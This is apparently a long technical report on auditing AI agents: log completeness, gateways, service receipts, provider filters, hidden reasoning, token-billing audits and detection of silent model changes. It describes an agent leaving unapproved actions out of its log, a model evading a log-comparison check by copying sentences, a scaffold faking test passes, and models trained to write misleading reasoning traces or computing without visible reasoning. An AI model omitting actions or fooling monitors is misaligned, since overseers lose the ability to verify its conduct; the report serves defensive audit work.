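Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better cryptography can't close this gap. Suppose an operator claims that a person approved every email the agent sent, and the auditor has only the agent's own log. The agent may have sent just two emails, both approved, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, including its signatures, chain and anchors, is identical in both cases. Because the claim is true in the first case and false in the second, the auditor can't soundly declare it supported or contradicted, and can only conclude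 that the log is not enough to decide.

Disproving the claim is easier. One email that the agent certainly sent is enough if a complete list of approvals doesn't include it. Zhao's proof assumes that the list comes from a system outside the agent's control.

Zhao's result also limits what a witness can establish. Halo-record's comparison with the witness can reveal that somebody deleted records after the witness stored their count, but it can't reveal an action that the recorder never wrote down. Halo-record's documentation calls this comparison a "completeness verdict", even though it acknowledges that an operator could leave an action out.

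### Gateways that the agent cannot bypass

The available remedies all add a record from a source that the falsifier doesn't control. The nearest such source is a gateway between the agent and everything it uses. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger at two points, logging every message between the scaffold and the model, and every process started or file changed on the machine. In 84 runs with GPT-5.5, they confined the agent to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection bypassed it.

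A program then compared the ledger with the scaffold's record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and anything found only in the record was an invention or a change. With the rules fixed before the runs, the program found 64 of 66 planted alterations and reported no invented or changed text in the 84 clean records.

The comparison of the two accounts needs exceptions for text that a scaffold legitimately writes itself. On an earlier set of 115 clean records, the exceptions chosen in advance still left 37 false alarms. A model that knew the rules also evaded the check by copying genuine sentences to a new place, which worked in all 35 attempts until the researchers changed one line of the program. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes. An agent that runs for months while the scaffold repeatedly summarises its context would need many more exceptions.

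Logging the model's traffic isn't enough if the scaffold also gives the model false data. Dai and colleagues built a scaffold that changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the record, so the false results appeared in both accounts. The process log still contained the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

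A gateway also needs a rule for what happens when it can't write a record. With the one Shaw tested, the client can be set to block the call, but by default it lets the call run and leaves a marker for the gap. Blocking is safer for the audit, but it means a full disk could halt the agent. On a laptop, one customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second at acceptable delays, far above Ash's average on February 1 of one tool call every 35 seconds.

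The operator may still run the gateway and could route some actions around it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program is running, but they have not built this.

### Receipts from the services the agent uses

The receiving service's records are often more reliable than the agent's own account of an action. For example, the message that Ash claimed to have deleted was still in the Proton mailbox. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would have the user's software, the agent and the service each keep a record, with a shared identifier linking the three.

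*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system in which the service an agent calls signs a receipt for each call. The receipt contains the type of action, its result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. In the paper's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a public log, and produced 467 bytes.

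Figuera acknowledges that an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, that a dishonest service can sign false ones, and that a public log may omit matching receipts from search results. No service had adopted the protocol when the draft appeared in May 2026, and services have little reason to do so.

An auditor can compare the agent's log with ordinary service logs, which are already available. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a company's mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would rule out the last explanation.

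### Reconciling with the model provider

The provider receives every request to a closed model, so its records are another independent check on the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger's copy byte for byte. An operator who rewrote the ledger could not have changed the provider's copies. The check works only where the provider stores the calls and lets the customer retrieve them.

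Usage and billing data offer a coarser check. If the agent's log lists 144 requests for a day and the provider counts 150 under the same access key, six requests are missing from the log. Totals don't show what was in those requests, and one missing entry could cancel out one duplicate. Also comparing the number of tokens (the units of text providers charge for) makes such a cancellation less likely. The agent needs its own key so that other programs' requests aren't counted with its own. The log and the provider may also count failed requests differently. Dai and colleagues compared full calls, not bills, so it is uncertain how small an omission the totals would reveal in practice.

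Even a perfect match covers only the model's traffic, so it would not reveal programs such as Ash's background scripts.

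## What the model provider does out of the builder's sight

On February 10, 2026, three replies from Quinn, one of the lab's agents on Kimi K2.5, stopped partway through. In the log excerpts that Shapira and colleagues published, a researcher named Avery asked Quinn to look up Can Rager, who studies which subjects language models refuse to discuss. Quinn searched and began a summary that broke off after the words "What they found: When asked". The recorded reason was "An unknown error occurred".

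Avery asked for help with the error, and Quinn went back to describing Rager's research. In the middle of a sentence about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the text switched to a Chinese line that translates as "I cannot answer it for the time being; let's change the topic". The same error then ended the reply. The third request was about a news headline on the 20-year prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Quinn listed the charges and the reactions abroad in its visible thinking, which broke off before any reply appeared.

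The excerpts rule out a failed search, because the thinking contains the facts that Quinn was about to report. They don't show what stopped the text. Shapira and colleagues blame the service run by Moonshot, Kimi's developer. A filter that reads the output and halts it would fit both the subjects of the replies and their abrupt endings, but no field in the excerpts mentions one. The Chinese sentence could have come from a filter or from the model, since developers also train models to refuse. A software fault could explain the second reply, which broke off at a marker that reasoning models use to open their thinking and that other programs might misread. Such a fault would not explain the third reply well, because that reply has no such marker.

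Two tests would have narrowed down the cause. The lab could have repeated each request several times, mixed with harmless requests of similar length, to see whether the errors depended on the subject. Because anyone can download Kimi K2.5, the lab could also have run the same weights on another host. If the errors disappeared there but the Chinese sentence still appeared, Moonshot's service probably caused the errors and the model wrote the sentence. A builder using a closed model can run only the first test, because the weights aren't available to download.

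### Text that the provider adds or drops

An exact copy of the builder's request may differ from what the model received, as it may when the provider compacts the conversation on its servers. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Thinking* describes several ways this happens with Claude. ("Thinking" is Anthropic's name for the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) For example, the service adds text to the prompt giving the thinking settings and the effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into a reply. The builder's log contains these settings as parameters, but not the text Anthropic adds.

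The service can also disable thinking for a request without returning an error. It does this when a scaffold switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result. Anthropic suggests checking whether the reply contains any thinking blocks, which hold the model's reasoning. In the usual adaptive mode, missing blocks are ambiguous because the model may also skip thinking when a request is simple.

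Switching models mid-conversation can also discard earlier reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read thinking blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, so when a scaffold moves a conversation from Fable to Opus, the service drops those blocks. The logged request still contains them, so an auditor could easily make the mistake of assuming that Opus worked from Fable's reasoning.

Some mismatches can cause errors that the builder sees. On seven recent models, the service checks whether the scaffold has changed the system prompt, the tool list or an earlier message since the model produced a thinking block. If it has, the request can fail. A scaffold that inserts a rewritten AGENTS.md into the system prompt halfway through a session could trigger this error.

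Providers also run some tools on their own servers. Anthropic's replies label these calls differently from the ones the scaffold must run, so the builder can log that they happened. But a gateway like Aegis can't hold these calls for approval, because they never pass through it.

Services that coordinate several agents behind one endpoint hide more. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, point out that the customer sees only the request, the final output and the reported usage. The provider could repeat internal calls to raise the bill, or replace a tool with a cheaper one. Their argument rests on the provider's incentives, but even with an honest provider, an auditor can't tell from the builder's log which internal agent or tool caused an error in the final answer.

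### Refusals and fallback models

A filter is much easier to audit when the reply identifies it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, many current Claude models come with safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request. When one does, the customer receives a normal reply with the stop reason "refusal" and a category for the policy area. In a sample from AWS, which also sells access to Claude, the reply is empty, the category is "cyber", and a sentence explains that the request triggered restrictions on cyber content.

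It is harder to tell a classifier's refusal from the model's own. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates three events:

- A classifier stops the reply, and the stop reason is "refusal".
- The input fails a validation check, and the service returns an error with code 400.
- The model itself declines, in ordinary text.

According to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the stop reason is "refusal" whether a classifier or the model itself declined, so only the category identifies a classifier. UK AISI warns in its documentation for Inspect that the category can be empty even when a classifier was responsible. An auditor who finds "refusal" with no category therefore can't be sure whether the classifier or the model declined.

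Inspect also stores these events under a different name, "content_filter". Other scaffolds may translate stop reasons differently, so the log should keep both the provider's original reply and the scaffold's version.

After a refusal, the builder can send the same request to another Claude model. With most Claude models, Anthropic's service does this itself if the original request lists a fallback. The next action then comes from the operator's second-choice model, which may not have the first model's reasoning. Retrying in the scaffold is better for an audit because both exchanges pass through the recorder. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool, TRACE, that logs both the requested and the reported model name for each run, which helps to spot such a switch.

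Anthropic also advises builders to reset the context automatically after a refusal. For an agent that has been running for days, this is a large change of state, and unless it is logged, nobody will know later why the agent lost track of a conversation. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, Anthropic ends the refused turn and leaves the session idle, so an operator may notice only that the agent has stopped responding.

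OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in its June 2026 version, describes a different kind of cut-off, which happens when the model uses up its limit of output tokens. The reply then has the status "incomplete", with the limit given as the reason. If this happens while the model is still reasoning, the customer pays for a reply with no visible text. The guide doesn't cover safety filters or rerouting. Before relying on any service's logs, a builder should find out which stop reasons the service can return and whether "error" is one of them.

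### What comes back of the reasoning

Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking. By October 2025, customers who needed full thinking from Claude 4 models had to contact Anthropic's sales team, according to its *extended thinking* documentation. The current documentation is stricter: "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought."

Customers can get a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a different model, instead of the full text. On newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the summary is off by default and the thinking field comes back empty. Each thinking block also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the scaffold sends back so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic can also withhold a passage for safety reasons, in which case the reply contains an encrypted block with no readable text.

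The encrypted copy is worth storing, although the builder can't read it. Anthropic's server decrypts these blocks to continue a conversation, so the company could in principle decrypt them in a dispute, but it doesn't offer to do so in its documentation.

The readable text may also include progress updates, which several recent models write between tool calls for the person watching the agent. If the builder asks for summaries, these updates arrive in the same form as the reasoning summaries, and Anthropic says the two can't be told apart. Another setting returns only the updates. A log field called "reasoning" may therefore contain progress updates.

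A builder might try to get around this by telling the agent, in AGENTS.md for example, to write out its internal reasoning in every reply so that it appears in the log. On several current models, that instruction can trigger a refusal in the category "reasoning_extraction", one of the three that Anthropic's billing guide lists, and the refusal could stop the agent.

OpenAI similarly hides the raw reasoning and gives customers a summary only if they ask for one. Customers who don't let OpenAI store their exchanges can ask for an encrypted copy of the reasoning and send it back with the next request. OpenAI also reports how many tokens the reasoning took. In one of its examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer could read 14% of the output tokens they paid for. OpenAI lets people see the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but *How to handle the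 raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the company's hosted models won't offer raw reasoning "for the time being".

Providers sometimes return no reasoning summary even when the builder requests one. In the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a participant confirmed that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini returned empty summaries at one setting while the other settings still worked. According to an earlier thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, o3 could omit its summary, particularly when the request included tools. Agents send tools with almost every request. An empty summary in a log is therefore not evidence that the model acted without reasoning.

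*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern at Google. Gemini customers received a summary, and Google kept the full trace but charged for it. This was true in 2025, so a builder using a newer Gemini model should check whether it still is.

### How much a full trace would prove

Quinn's visible thinking was useful evidence because it showed that the model had collected the facts about Jimmy Lai and was preparing to explain them. If the trace had been hidden, an investigator could not have used it to establish this. A trace is most useful for checking against other records. It is less reliable as an account of why the model did something.

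*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reviews earlier evidence, including several studies that found models settling on an answer and then writing a justification for it. In *Reasoning theater*, a 2026 study, Boppana and colleagues could decode a model's final answer from its internal activations far earlier in the trace than a monitor could detect it from the text. Someone reading such a trace would see the model apparently weighing its options after it had very likely already chosen one. The finding isn't conclusive, because the model may not use the information that researchers can decode from it.

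Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether models can do useful work without writing it down. They gave 13 models arithmetic problems and required an immediate answer. In one version, the prompt included filler before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every problem, so it gave the model more text to process but no information about the problem.

Many models did better with the filler, by up to 13 percentage points according to the paper's summary. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on arithmetic but almost nothing on multiplication. GPT-5.5 already had nearly every answer right, and a few models did slightly worse. The paper also reports a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler directly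 into that model's replies, and they warn that the result may reflect which answers they were able to count.

In a second experiment, more relevant to auditors, Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers but answer "N/A" whenever the correct product was odd. This required it to work out whether the product was odd before writing it. The model followed the rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other problems held up. An auditor could not tell from the text whether the model had done the calculation. On two harder versions of the rule, the filler made no significant difference.

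These were small synthetic tasks, and writing the reasoning out still helped far more than filler did. Filler may not always help by giving the model room to calculate. In one test on an open-weight model, it still helped when it had no access to the question. The researchers also say they have not shown a model evading a monitor in a realistic case of misconduct.

A reasoning trace probably contains more of what mattered when the agent's task is long. Korbak and colleagues, whom Baherwani and colleagues cite, argue that hard problems often force a model to write its reasoning down, and planning a week of work is more like those problems than multiplication is. But deciding to leave one approval out of the plan might take no more work than checking whether a number is odd, so the trace might not show it.

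Training can also make a trace misleading. When Baherwani and colleagues rewarded an open-weight model for traces that would confuse another model, it learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and continue to a wrong conclusion. It then gave the correct answer anyway. A person who read only the end of the trace would have expected the wrong answer.

A summary of the model's reasoning is weaker evidence than the trace itself. If the summary doesn't mention the operator's rule about approvals, either the rule played no part in the reasoning or the summarising model left it out.

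### Whether to log reasoning at all

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning traces out of the Agent Flight Recorder. Besides possible contractual bans, they argue that the traces differ between providers and model versions, and that storing them raises privacy and intellectual property concerns.

Others want the agent's reasoning in the log. International guidance for agent developers from July 2026 calls for traces that include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes a format with a "cognitive" part for the agent's deliberation, alongside its operations and their context. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also treats reasoning as its own type of log content. It counts a system as recording reasoning only if the log contains explicit plans or rationales,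 so that readers don't have to infer them from prompts and actions.

Instability is the weakest of the three arguments against logging. Web pages change too, which makes a log of the text an agent fetched more useful. Privacy is a better argument, because a trace can repeat passages from someone's mail in a place where nobody thinks to redact them.

Much of this dispute has no practical effect with closed models, because a builder can't log how the agent rejected a plan if the provider returns an empty field. The builder can still choose whether to keep the summaries. They seem worth keeping where the contract allows it, in a separate field with tighter access than the action records. Each entry should be labeled with the type of text (a summary, a progress update, an encrypted block or nothing) and the display setting that was on. An investigator can then use a summary as a lead and look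 for confirmation in the tool calls, without mistaking it for the model's actual reasoning.

### Checking a count of tokens nobody can see

Comparing token totals with the provider's bill can reveal requests missing from the log. But with reasoning models, the builder can't independently count most of the tokens. In tests of four OpenAI models from 2025, *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* measured between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token. Only the provider reports the number of reasoning tokens, and it earns more when that number is higher.

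Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose a check by a trusted outside auditor. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and computes a fingerprint for each token:

f_i = E(B_j) ∥ E(r_i)

Here r_i is the token, B_j is the block it belongs to, and E is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The auditor chooses E so that the provider can't tamper with it. The provider hashes the fingerprints, builds a Merkle tree from them and gives the auditor the root. When a customer doubts a bill, the auditor asks for a sample of fingerprints and checks them against the root.

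This catches a provider that just reports a higher token count, but not one that pads the reasoning with junk tokens and hashes them too. CoIn therefore uses two small neural networks to estimate whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. If the scores are too low, the auditor samples more blocks, and flags the provider if none passes.

CoIn's detection rate peaked at 94.7%, when there were three fake tokens for every real one, and was 40.1% when only one token in ten was fake. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider gains little from such small additions. That is true of a single request but less true of an agent that sends 144 requests a day for months. They ran the tests on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public, and the method works on a closed model only if the provider cooperates. It also raises false alarms, after which an honest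 provider would have to disclose the original reasoning to clear itself.

PALACE, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, works from the customer's side. A small language model reads the request and the answer and estimates how many reasoning tokens lay between them. To train it, the researchers used examples with known reasoning lengths and gave each estimate ŷ of a true count y the reward

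R = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y)

so that an exact estimate earned 1 and an estimate twice as high as the truth earned nothing. The customer compares the estimate with the provider's figure and becomes suspicious if the two are far apart.

Only a large gap between PALACE's estimate and the billed token count is evidence of overcharging. Wang and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within 33% of the true count, and the versions built on Qwen models met that standard in 58% to 88% of cases, depending on the subject. If the reasoning took 3,000 tokens, any estimate from 2,010 to 3,990 would count as correct. A provider could therefore add a fifth to every bill without any single request standing out. Errors partly cancel over many requests, but the totals were still off by about 5% to 17%. PALACE also depends on the provider's help, because its training examples have to come from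 the provider's own model, with the reasoning included.

Neither method shows what the reasoning was about. Suppose an agent sends an email without approval after 1,024 tokens of hidden reasoning. The model may have looked for the operator's permission and misread an old message, or it may have worked out how to avoid asking. The token count, the bill and the email would be the same in both cases.

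Apart from billing, CoIn's Merkle root could still help an audit because it commits the provider to one version of the reasoning at the time of the request. If the provider later disclosed a trace in a dispute, the auditor could recompute the fingerprints and check whether they produced the same root, provided that the embedding model gave identical numbers on both machines. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the trace since the request, but not that the trace gives the real reason for the email.

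## Checking whether the model behind the endpoint has changed

Suppose a builder tests an agent in March on 100 made-up supplier emails, and the agent asks the operator before every payment. In May the agent pays a bill without asking. The log shows the same model name in both months, but the March result is relevant to the May payment only if that name still referred to the same system.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call this condition referential stability. They write r(i; c) for the system that a request with the name i reaches in circumstances c, such as a particular time, region or account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if

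r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where s is always the same configuration. A configuration includes the weights, system prompts, safety classifiers, sampling settings, server software and hardware, as far as they could affect the behaviour under test. If the condition fails, the March finding becomes an "unbound" claim. It may still be true of the system the builder tested, but nobody can tell which later requests reached that system.

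With ordinary software, an auditor can settle the matter by hashing the program. The customer of a closed model has no file to hash.

### Changes under an unchanged name

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the damage, and on April 28 began a rollback that took about a day. Within six days, users had talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with a different prompt, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its tests before launch had mostly looked good. This happened in ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that agents using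 the API received the same update.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault that summer, with no new model involved. From August 5, the fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so a customer who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. One agent could have had poor answers for days while another had none, and the average would not have been accurate for either agent.

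Two more faults overlapped with the first. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other disrupted how Claude Haiku 3.5 selected its words. Misrouting also varied by service. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Builders should therefore log which service carried each request and run any test through the same account and service as the agent.

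Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' reports helped Anthropic pinpoint the faults. Once Anthropic published the dates of the faults, a builder who had stored full replies could have searched them for stray Thai characters.

Status pages are a quicker source but often give little detail. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into a model in its API, at first without giving a cause or describing the symptoms. Such notices are worth saving with the log because they provide a date to compare with the agent's behaviour.

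### OpenAI's system_fingerprint

Replies from OpenAI's older completions service include a system_fingerprint, a short string that identifies the configuration behind the reply. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the configuration had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between March 11 and May 10, 2026, for six model names, four of which were dated snapshots that customers expect to stay fixed. They always sent the same prompt from the same account, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The steadiest name, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in 18.8% of replies. gpt-4.1 returned 223, and the most common appeared in 7.2%. Even for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, two replies picked at random from those two months would have had different fingerprints at least 81% of the time.

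Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable enough to base an audit finding on. An alarm based on the field would go off constantly. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the string depends on, and moving to another group of servers might change it without noticeably affecting the answers, so the result doesn't mean that gpt-4.1 had 223 versions. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API.

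### Tracking log-probabilities

Other tests measure the model's token probabilities. Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. If the most likely token's probability falls from 62% to 58%, a reader probably won't notice a difference in the text, but the log-probability will change.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and store the log-probabilities. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes requests in batches and other customers' requests affect the calculation. The researchers therefore compare averages. If token i has the average log-probability a_i in the earlier sample and b_i in the later one, the distance over n tokens is

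S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

To check whether S is larger than chance would produce, the method pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and computes S for each split. If very few random splits give a value as large as the original S, the two samples probably came from different systems. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

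The researchers then tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but nobody has confirmed them. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

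Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Open-weight endpoints also changed more often, about 1.1 times per year each, compared with about 0.3 for closed-model endpoints. These rates count OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure as the closed-model providers. Outside hosts run most open-weight endpoints, and each chooses its own software and hardware.

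None of the suspected changes was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints for that snapshot. The two studies cover different months, so they don't conflict, but together they suggest that much of the fingerprint rotation has little effect on the output.

Few builders can use this test. In 2025, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also interfere with the test unintentionally. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models for customers using OpenRouter, so those customers could no longer send the cheap one-token request.

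### Prompts where two tokens tie

When an API doesn't return log-probabilities, the builder sees only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that makes text almost as informative as log-probabilities. It uses prompts called border inputs, for which two possible first tokens are tied as the most likely.

It relies on how temperature works. The service turns the model's raw scores z_i into probabilities with

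p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

where τ is the temperature. For two leading tokens whose scores differ by δ, the odds are exp(δ/τ) to 1. Suppose they start in an exact tie and a small update gives one of them a lead of 0.02. At a temperature of 1 the split moves from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5, and it would take tens of thousands of replies to notice. At 0.01 the odds become e², so the leading token appears 88% of the time. At lower temperatures still, the other token practically disappears.

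If one token already leads by 1, the same update changes the odds at a temperature of 0.01 from e¹⁰⁰ to e¹⁰², and every reply looks the same as before. So a low temperature helps reveal the update only if the top tokens are tied.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The ease of detecting a small change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR² = (1/τ²) hᵀJᵀΣJh

where h is the direction of the change in the weights, J describes how the scores respond to it, and Σ is the covariance of the output probabilities. Let k be the number of tokens tied for the highest score. As τ approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if k = 1, because Σ vanishes faster than 1/τ² grows. If k is 2 or more, Σ doesn't vanish, and the ratio grows without limit for almost every direction of change. The researchers call this a phase transition.

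Exact ties should be very rare, but computers round the scores, and the servers' arithmetic varies slightly between requests. To find ties, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference, then samples them again later to check whether the tie has persisted.

If two tokens are equally likely, ten replies will all be identical with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 2/1024, or about 0.2%, so ten identical replies are strong evidence that the tokens are no longer tied. Run hourly, this test would still raise about 17 false alarms a year. Spreading the requests over several prompts is more efficient. Three identical replies to one prompt are weak evidence, since they occur a quarter of the time when the tokens are tied, but the chance that five such prompts all give three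 identical replies is (1/4)⁵, or 1/1024, and the test takes only 15 requests. Chauvin and colleagues also chose five prompts with three replies each, but they average the shift across prompts instead of requiring all three replies to match on every prompt.

These calculations assume an even split and independent replies. If the tokens appear 80% and 20% of the time, about 11% of checks will return ten identical replies even when the model hasn't changed, so the reference sample has to be large enough to measure the split.

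The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. More prompts and some extra spending on reasoning tokens raised this to 78%. But they excluded endpoints costing more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the figures may not hold for the expensive closed models that many agents use.

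The monitoring covered a separate group of 53 endpoints, checked daily for 23 days. Eight showed lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

Reasoning models are a problem for B3IT. It could not be tested on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock, because the service hid their reasoning, including the first token. Builders will face the same obstacle with any closed model that reasons before it answers and returns only a summary of that reasoning.

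B3IT won't work as designed on an endpoint that ignores or rejects the temperature setting, so the builder needs a test that runs at the default temperature. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) probed 36 endpoints for two open-weight models and found six that ignored the setting. A builder can check for this by sending the same prompts at temperatures 0 and 1 and comparing how much the answers vary. A service that rejects the setting returns an error.

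A service that accepts a temperature of zero may still handle it with special code. In December 2024, Anthropic found that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround that applied only at that setting. A test at temperature zero may therefore run code that the agent's ordinary requests never use.

### Comparing ordinary replies over time

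Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, which needs neither log-probabilities nor a special temperature setting. It sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts many times, converts the short replies into lists of numbers that reflect their content, and measures the distance between the new set of replies and the old one. Random reshuffling again shows how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. The program adds up the evidence over successive checks, so a weak but persistent shift eventually triggers an alarm.

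In tests on a local server, the program detected a new model family, a new version, different server software and coarser rounding of the weights at the first check after each change. It needed 18 hourly checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each check requires 800 requests of a few tokens each. An agent that checks mail every half hour, using three requests each time, would take five and a half days to make 800 requests.

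### Comparing with a reference copy

All the methods so far compare an endpoint with its own past. They can show that it has changed since the first check, but not that it was the advertised model to begin with. To show that, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to run locally.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times. They score every reply by how far down its words fall in the local model's list of likely next tokens, then rank the endpoint's reply among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly. If the endpoint runs a different model, the ranks tend to bunch together.

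The test was good at detecting hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safeguards. Providers may also quantise a model, rounding its weights to save memory and money. The test often detected rounding to 4 bits, but almost never detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

An honest host can fail such a test simply because it uses a different temperature or adds a default system prompt. Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL to allow for these differences. For each reply, it computes

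z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

where s_t is how surprising the local model finds the t-th token, H_t is how surprising it would expect that token to be, and σ_t² is the expected variance. It then finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which absorbs most of the differences between honest hosts. Finally, it counts the replies that still score above 3. If an endpoint sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, those replies tend to stand out.

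With 200 requests, API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, API-TAIL detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was an earlier release of the advertised model. In one of those, API-TAIL detected the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the replies. Mei and colleagues also report that the rank-based test detected nothing at the 10% rate after they calibrated it to tolerate the same differences in honest endpoints, though they adapted that test themselves.

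A builder on a closed model normally has no weights to run and can't use either method.

| Test | Requests to the service per check | On a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1, repeated hourly | Only if the service returns log-probabilities |
| B3IT | 15 | Only with a visible first token and control of the temperature |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | Yes |
| Rank-based test | 100 | No |
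| API-TAIL | 200 | No |

The nearest thing to a reference copy of the model is a stored set of replies from the same endpoint. The builder has to collect these replies on the day of the audit, because a baseline from May can't show whether the model changed in April. Some closed models are also available through a second company, as OpenAI's are through Azure. Comparing the two services can show that they differ, but not which one matches the system the builder audited.

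### From a changed endpoint to a changed agent

Detecting a change doesn't reveal its cause. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about an endpoint run by the hosting company Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, so the alarm was correct, but the cause was not a new model. In November 2025, Moonshot's own Kimi K2 endpoint showed no change, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every check, which gives an auditor no useful date to investigate.

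An alarm also doesn't show whether the agent will act differently. One step of fine-tuning can shift the log-probabilities after the letter "x" without affecting whether the agent asks before paying a bill. Conversely, a new filter for a particular subject, or a setting that shortens long answers, might change how the agent behaves without affecting the first token of the response to any test prompt.

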